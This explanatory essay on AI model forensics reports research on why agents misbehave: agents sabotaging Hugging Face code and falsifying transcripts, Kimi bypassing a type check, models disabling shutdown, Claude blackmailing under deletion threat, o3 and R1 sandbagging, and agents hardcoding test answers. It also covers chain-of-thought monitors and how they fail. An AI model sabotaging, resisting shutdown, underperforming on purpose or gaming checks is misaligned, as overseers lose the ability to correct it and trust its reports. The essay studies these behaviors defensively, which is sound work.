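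For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen because the agents had interacted with the board. The investigators already had some of them. To estimate how complete their collection was, they took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the actions that produced them. They found the exact action for 93 and a likely author for six more. The participation figures come from this much better collection. But the finding that agents often knew the attack was outside their task relies partly on a check of 10 to 30 transcripts from the earlier sample. That check shows that some agents knew, but it is less useful for estimating how many.

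The investigators also could not rerun the main model to test its motives, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. They had to rely on what the agents had already done and written.

About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. Those the investigators found were small, obvious tests, so they probably did not affect the main conclusions, though subtler changes might have escaped notice. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the investigators' finding, because they believed they had the real transcripts, not copies the agents could edit.

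The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. When one described the malicious change to Hugging Face's code, it did not make clear that the agent's description was deceptive. A second analyst, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated its seriousness, since other agents on the board had approved the change. This could make the attackers seem better intentioned than they were, or their teamwork seem more impressive than it was.

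GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that carried out the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

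## Establishing why an AI agent acted

Wijk and colleagues could read the reasoning of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but they couldn't run the main model again to test their explanation. An investigator who still has the model can read what the agent wrote as it worked, then put the agent back in the same situation, change one thing and see whether it still acts the same way. Nobody can do this with a person. A court can't rerun the week before the fire to see whether Bob would have burned down his garage without the insurance.

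The reason an agent acted affects how a company should respond. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post by researchers who call the search for such reasons "model forensics", describes a hypothetical agent that deletes the code that monitors it. If the agent only wanted to make a program faster, a simple filter that requires a person to approve deletions should be enough. An agent that was trying to escape monitoring would look for a way around the filter, so the company would need stronger and more expensive safeguards.

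### From the chain of thought to a test

Singh, Kroiz and colleagues (2026), in *Model Incrimination*, built six situations in which AI agents do something worrying and then tried to find out why. Their procedure comes down to four steps:

1. Read the chain of thought for possible explanations.
2. Work out what else the agent should do if each explanation is true.
3. Change the prompt or the files to test those predictions, and run the agent many times.
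4. If the act was deliberate, find out whether the agent knew it was going against the user's wishes.

The chain of thought is a source of hypotheses about why an agent acted, but it doesn't prove them, because the reasons an agent writes down may not be the ones that caused the action. The third step is a counterfactual test, which comes close to the definition of intent as what an agent would have done if things had been different. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues have no independent record of why a model acted, so they look for agreement among several tests with different weaknesses.

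The last step depends on what the agent knew. The researchers call a harmful act "misalignment" if the agent knew it was violating the user's intent and went ahead, and a "mistake" if it didn't realize it was causing harm. By this standard, an agent can be misaligned without wanting to hurt anyone if it knows the user would object.

### Why Kimi K2 Thinking took a shortcut

In one of the six cases, the researchers asked Moonshot's model Kimi K2 Thinking to add an automatic check to a software library and then save a small file to the project. The check blocks any change while the library contains type errors, which are places where the code handles the wrong kind of data. The library already had many type errors, so the check blocked Kimi's own change. Kimi could fix all the errors or break its instructions by getting around the check. It got around the check in 13% of runs.

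Kimi's chain of thought often contained remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work". It also contained arguments that Kimi's approach was more proper than the user's. Kimi might have been avoiding work, or it might have mistakenly thought it should leave the errors alone. The table shows how the researchers tested these explanations and then looked for signs that Kimi knew the user would object.

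| Explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi was avoiding work | With fewer errors to fix, it takes the shortcut less often | The rate fell steadily |
| Kimi thought it should leave the errors alone | When someone describes the situation in the third person, it sometimes recommends leaving them | It never did |
| Kimi knew the user would object | After a shortcut, it more often chooses a narrow review that would miss the shortcut | No sign of this |

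The first two results are good evidence of laziness, because misunderstanding the task would not explain why the model's behavior changed with the amount of work.

The third result is much less informative. The researchers point out that Kimi may have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice of reviews or been unwilling to cover anything up. An agent can also break a rule knowingly and admit it. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports that a later model, Kimi K3, cheated in 83 of 120 coding runs by writing code to satisfy a faulty test. In 70 of those runs, it explained the problem and asked the team to correct the test. K2 Thinking never recommended leaving the errors, as the second row of the table shows, which suggests that it could tell what the user wanted. The researchers conclude that the laziness was real but that they have no substantial evidence of misalignment,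 though they say they "could easily be wrong".

The low rate also means a few reruns prove little. If a change to the prompt had no effect, ten runs would still contain no shortcuts about a quarter of the time (0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.25). With 30 runs, the chance of seeing none falls to about 1.5%.

### Alarming acts with ordinary causes

Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, found that models working on math problems would disable a mechanism that was about to shut them down, even when their instructions told them to allow it. The instructions didn't make clear whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first, so what looked like self-preservation could have been an attempt to finish the task. When researchers told the models to put the shutdown first, they stopped resisting. According to a post by Kroiz, Singh and colleagues, this was true even when the models learned that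 their developers would wipe and replace them.

The test is convincing because the researchers clarified the instructions without removing the threat, so a model that was trying to survive would have had at least as much reason to resist after the change.

Behavior that looks deceptive is sometimes careless. In one of the tests in *Propensity Inference* (2026), a model had to review records of another system's behavior for cheating and decide whether the company should halt that system's release. Many models failed to report the cheating, which could have been a cover-up, but they had often not read all the records. Metadata such as a log of which files the model opened could reveal this oversight without anyone reading the model's reasoning.

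Blackmail is a less clear example. In tests where models faced deletion, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed someone in 86% of runs. Its prompt told it to analyze its situation and what that implied for its "ability to continue pursuing your goals". *If we had a misalignment warning shot* recounts that the rate fell to 18% when Hopman and colleagues removed that instruction. Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation in the model's reasoning had almost no effect on how often it blackmailed someone.

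These results are good evidence that the prompt caused most of the blackmail and that self-preservation may not have been the reason. But the prompt doesn't excuse the blackmail, because most employees told to think about their goals would not threaten a colleague, and the model still did so in almost one run in five without that instruction. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing this behavior in its original blackmail tests.

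### When removing a behavior proves little

Almost any behavior will disappear if the situation changes enough. A burglar may walk past a house because a police car is outside, but that doesn't show he breaks into other houses by mistake. An investigator who tries enough changes will probably find one that makes an agent behave well, and could then blame the original wording for what the agent did.

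In another test, Kimi K2 Thinking had to write a prompt that would help an older model solve math problems, and it could check its work on a set of practice questions. It often copied the practice answers into the prompt. It stopped when the researchers made it write down after every turn whether it was at risk of doing this. They concluded that it had shown poor judgment and had not been trying to cheat. But the change may also have made Kimi expect someone to check, as well as reminding it of the problem, so it might have stopped even if it had been trying to cheat.

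The same objection applies to the dispute over why OpenAI's o3 deliberately underperformed in an earlier test. Some people took this as a sign that it wanted to avoid retraining. Kroiz, Singh and colleagues built a similar test in which the prompt included the sentence "We want to determine whether you can be deployed". According to a file the models then saw, those scoring above 50% in arithmetic would not be deployed and would have their knowledge of arithmetic removed. o3 scored 50% or less in 31.6% of runs, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 60.5%.

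R1's chain of thought suggested a misunderstanding. R1 often quoted the sentence about deployment, combined it with the 50% limit and concluded that the user was asking for a low score. The researchers deleted the sentence and moved the threat to a list of past changes at the bottom of the file, with a note that the developers had taken the section out so that models wouldn't see it, but that the policy still applied. The rate of low scores fell to 4.2% for R1 and to zero for o3. The researchers concluded that confusion about the user's wishes fully explained why both models had underperformed.

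A skeptic could object that the new version also made the threat less prominent, so a model that did want to avoid retraining might have scored better because it overlooked the note or took it less seriously. The researchers partly addressed this objection by stating in the note that the policy still applied, which left the models a reason to underperform. They also accept that an edit can have side effects, and recommend supporting any conclusion with independent evidence.

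For R1, the chain of thought provides such evidence. The explanation for o3 rests mainly on the drop in low scores, so "fully explained" is too strong. A useful test would keep the confusing wording but make another model's deployment depend on the score. A model that misread the file as a request would still aim for a low score, but a model protecting itself would have no reason to.

Investigators can also clear a model that is underperforming on purpose. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which auditors could not reliably distinguish such models from ordinary ones.

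### When stated reasons mislead

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, a program that automates much of the work of finding out why a model acted as it did. CHIVE runs a model 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and looks for odd behavior. An AI investigator then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find the cause, which costs about $1 to $2 per case.

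In one case, Google's Gemma 3 gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 runs when describing a short piece of code that picks a random number. The code took two numbers named "max" and "min", but "max" was not the highest number it could pick. When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 runs.

CHIVE also found reasoning that pointed to the wrong cause. A small model, Qwen3-8B, had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and the reason given in its chain of thought was that the show "was a big hit". But the show was first on the list, and when the investigator moved it to the end, the model picked it in only four of 30 runs.

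Nothing suggests that Qwen3-8B was hiding the real reason. Its explanation sounded sensible, like many that people give for their own choices, and an analyst with only the transcript would probably have believed it.

An agent may also give so many reasons that the important one is hard to find. In a test that Singh, Kroiz and colleagues describe in an earlier post, Kimi K2.5 had to improve a company's email asking an investor for money. It discovered that the main client was using the company's product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, it added a warning to the email. It cited ethics, the law and the investor's interests, among other things.

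Removing the ethical content from the files lowered the rate to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single change. Yet ethics was not the reason Kimi cited most often. Kimi warned the company's board in 88% of runs but a regulator in only 23%, which suggests that whether the recipient had a financial stake also affected its decision.

This test also shows that changing only one thing at a time can mislead. Moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference by itself, but it lowered the rate once the researchers had removed several other reasons to give a warning. An investigator who stopped after the first test would have wrongly concluded that the country was irrelevant. Similarly, Louis would still plant his bomb if only one of his two intended victims were going to die anyway.

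A model's answers about what it would do are also poor evidence of how it will act. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* compares models' answers to written dilemmas with their behavior on coding tasks. Kimi K3 never chose a shortcut in 200 dilemmas but took one in 69% of the coding runs. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash chose a shortcut in two dilemmas and cheated in all 120 coding runs. Across all the models and conditions, stated willingness to cheat barely correlated with actual cheating (0.08).

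Asking the agent afterwards why it acted may not help much either. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behavior. Each model learned to predict the other's behavior just as well from the same data. This suggests the models had no special insight into themselves, though larger models or more training might give a different result.

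### Tools that read a model's internal activity

Researchers have built tools meant to show what is happening inside a model as it works. CHIVE made it possible to test whether these tools help explain behavior. An AI predictor read a transcript and a proposed change to the prompt, then estimated the probability that the change would greatly alter the model's behavior. Karvonen and colleagues had already tried each change, so they knew whether it did.

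Some predictors could also use one of three tools. An activation oracle answers questions about the model's internal activity, a natural-language autoencoder describes that activity in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks it down into labeled features. The table gives the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma 3. Each score is the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect predictor 1.

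| Predictor | Transcript only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two made Gemini's clearly worse. The tools' output usually mentioned both the behavior and the relevant part of the prompt, but these were already in the predictor's transcript. The predictor needed the link between them, which the natural-language autoencoder's output made explicit for only 0.6% of the changes that mattered.

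In one case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on Twitch, but the user hadn't named a streamer. Gemma used "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of another tool. The predictor that read only the transcript correctly identified this source. The predictor that also had the extra descriptions got it wrong. Xqc is a famous streamer, and the descriptions suggested that Gemma was thinking of famous streamers.

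Most of the behaviors in this test were simple mistakes or odd choices. The tools may be more useful for something like a plan to deceive, especially one the model never writes down, but developers can rarely check the answer in those cases. Anthropic uses similar tools in its published safety assessments to support claims, for example that a model viewed getting around its permissions as legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, say that causal claims based on these tools should count only as suggestive evidence. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* adds that evidence from a model's internals alone is unlikely to convince many people.

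Even the best predictor ranked a false claim above a true one about 18% of the time, which is a good reason to run the experiment whenever possible.

### Monitoring actions and monitoring reasoning

A company can't investigate every run this thoroughly, so it needs monitors to pick out the suspicious ones. Some monitors see only an agent's actions, while others also read its reasoning. In a 2025 study at OpenAI, Baker and colleagues found that a weaker model was far better at catching a stronger one cheating on coding tasks when it could read the stronger model's chain of thought. They also warned against training models to keep suspicious thoughts out of their reasoning, because a model may learn to hide the thoughts and keep cheating.

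Later that year, Guan and colleagues, another team at OpenAI, proposed judging reasoning by how well it lets a monitor predict facts about an agent's behavior. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that this isn't enough for an investigation, because a monitor may answer "Is this agent cheating?" without suggesting any explanation that its designers hadn't thought of.

Karvonen and colleagues are less worried about finding explanations. They gave two older Claude models short descriptions of four puzzling behaviors whose causes other researchers had reported. The models named the reported cause among their first three guesses at least 60% of the time, without seeing any reasoning. If that holds for more complicated behavior, choosing between explanations will be harder than coming up with them.

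Newer evidence still supports reading what agents write. In a repeat of the CHIVE test on a model that reasons before answering, the predictor with only the transcript scored 0.87, compared with about 0.81 in the main test. The visible reasoning probably helped, though the two tests also used different sets of claims.

Monitors can learn the wrong signal, however. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, by Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, tested a detector for deliberate underperformance in models' text. It caught 89% of cases when the deceptive and honest answers came from different models, but only 2% when they came from the same model, because it had learned to recognize which model was writing. The paper also found that a monitor tended to treat wrong answers as suspicious, which would make an honest but weak model look deceptive.

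### Making an agent state its reasons

An agent fixing a program might run a command that disables line 22 of a test file. It could be trying an experiment it plans to undo, or switching off a test it can't pass. *EPISTEME* (Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes the agent explain each command before it runs. The agent has to label the command as one of seven types, such as "collect-info" or "change-state", and write a reason of at least 20 characters. The system then compares the files before and after the command. If the agent said it was only looking but a file changed, the system records a contradiction.

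Bobadilla and colleagues tested two models on 206 coding tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so an agent could pass only by cheating. The agents cheated in 49 of the 400 runs they completed. In 44 of those 49 runs (90%), at least one of the agent's stated reasons revealed the cheating. One agent wrote that it would add "a hardcoded lookup table of expected values to pass the unit tests".

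Comparing the declarations with the actual effects added nothing, because it found contradictions in only three cheating runs and the agents had disclosed the cheating in all three. This is partly because agents mostly changed code with editing tools. The system assigned the type for those tools itself, so there was no declaration to contradict.

The result is therefore encouraging about how openly these two models describe cheating, but it is little evidence about agents that lie, because nothing in the test gave the models a reason to hide what they were doing. The 90% implies a miss rate of 10%, but the false positive rate is unknown because the people judging the reasons looked only at runs with cheating. The experiment also had no comparison group without the requirement to give reasons, so it can't show how much that requirement contributed.

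An agent's honest reason could still be mistaken, like the one Qwen3-8B gave for choosing *Phineas and Ferb*. But a record of reasons written before each act is useful because an investigator can derive predictions from those reasons and test them.

### What to keep after an incident

To rerun an incident, an investigator needs the following:

- **The full transcript**, including the original instructions, the agent's reasoning and the result of every tool call.
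- **Copies of the files** as they were at the time, since the agent may have changed or deleted them.
- **The model itself**, in the same version and with the same settings. A newer version may behave differently for reasons that have nothing to do with the incident.

The agent should not be able to edit these records, so EPISTEME writes its log outside the agent's workspace. The falsified entries in OpenAI's transcripts show that tampering is a real risk.

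With a complete record, an investigator can restart the agent from different points in the transcript. If the agent almost always takes the harmful action when restarted after step 40 but rarely does when restarted after step 39, step 40 is worth examining closely. This can save a lot of reading when a transcript has thousands of steps.

An agent's behavior is partly random, so even perfect records don't guarantee that a rerun will repeat exactly what it did. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) notes that earlier work on autonomous agents identified this randomness as a fundamental limit on reconstructing events. Reruns can show how often an agent acts a certain way in a given situation and what changes that rate, but they can't prove that the same cause was at work on the occasion under investigation.

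Outside services are also hard to reproduce in an experiment. Investigators can't let an agent break into a company's servers again, and the servers will have changed since the first break-in. They could have a language model imitate the servers' responses, but if the imitation is unconvincing, the agent may detect the test and behave differently.
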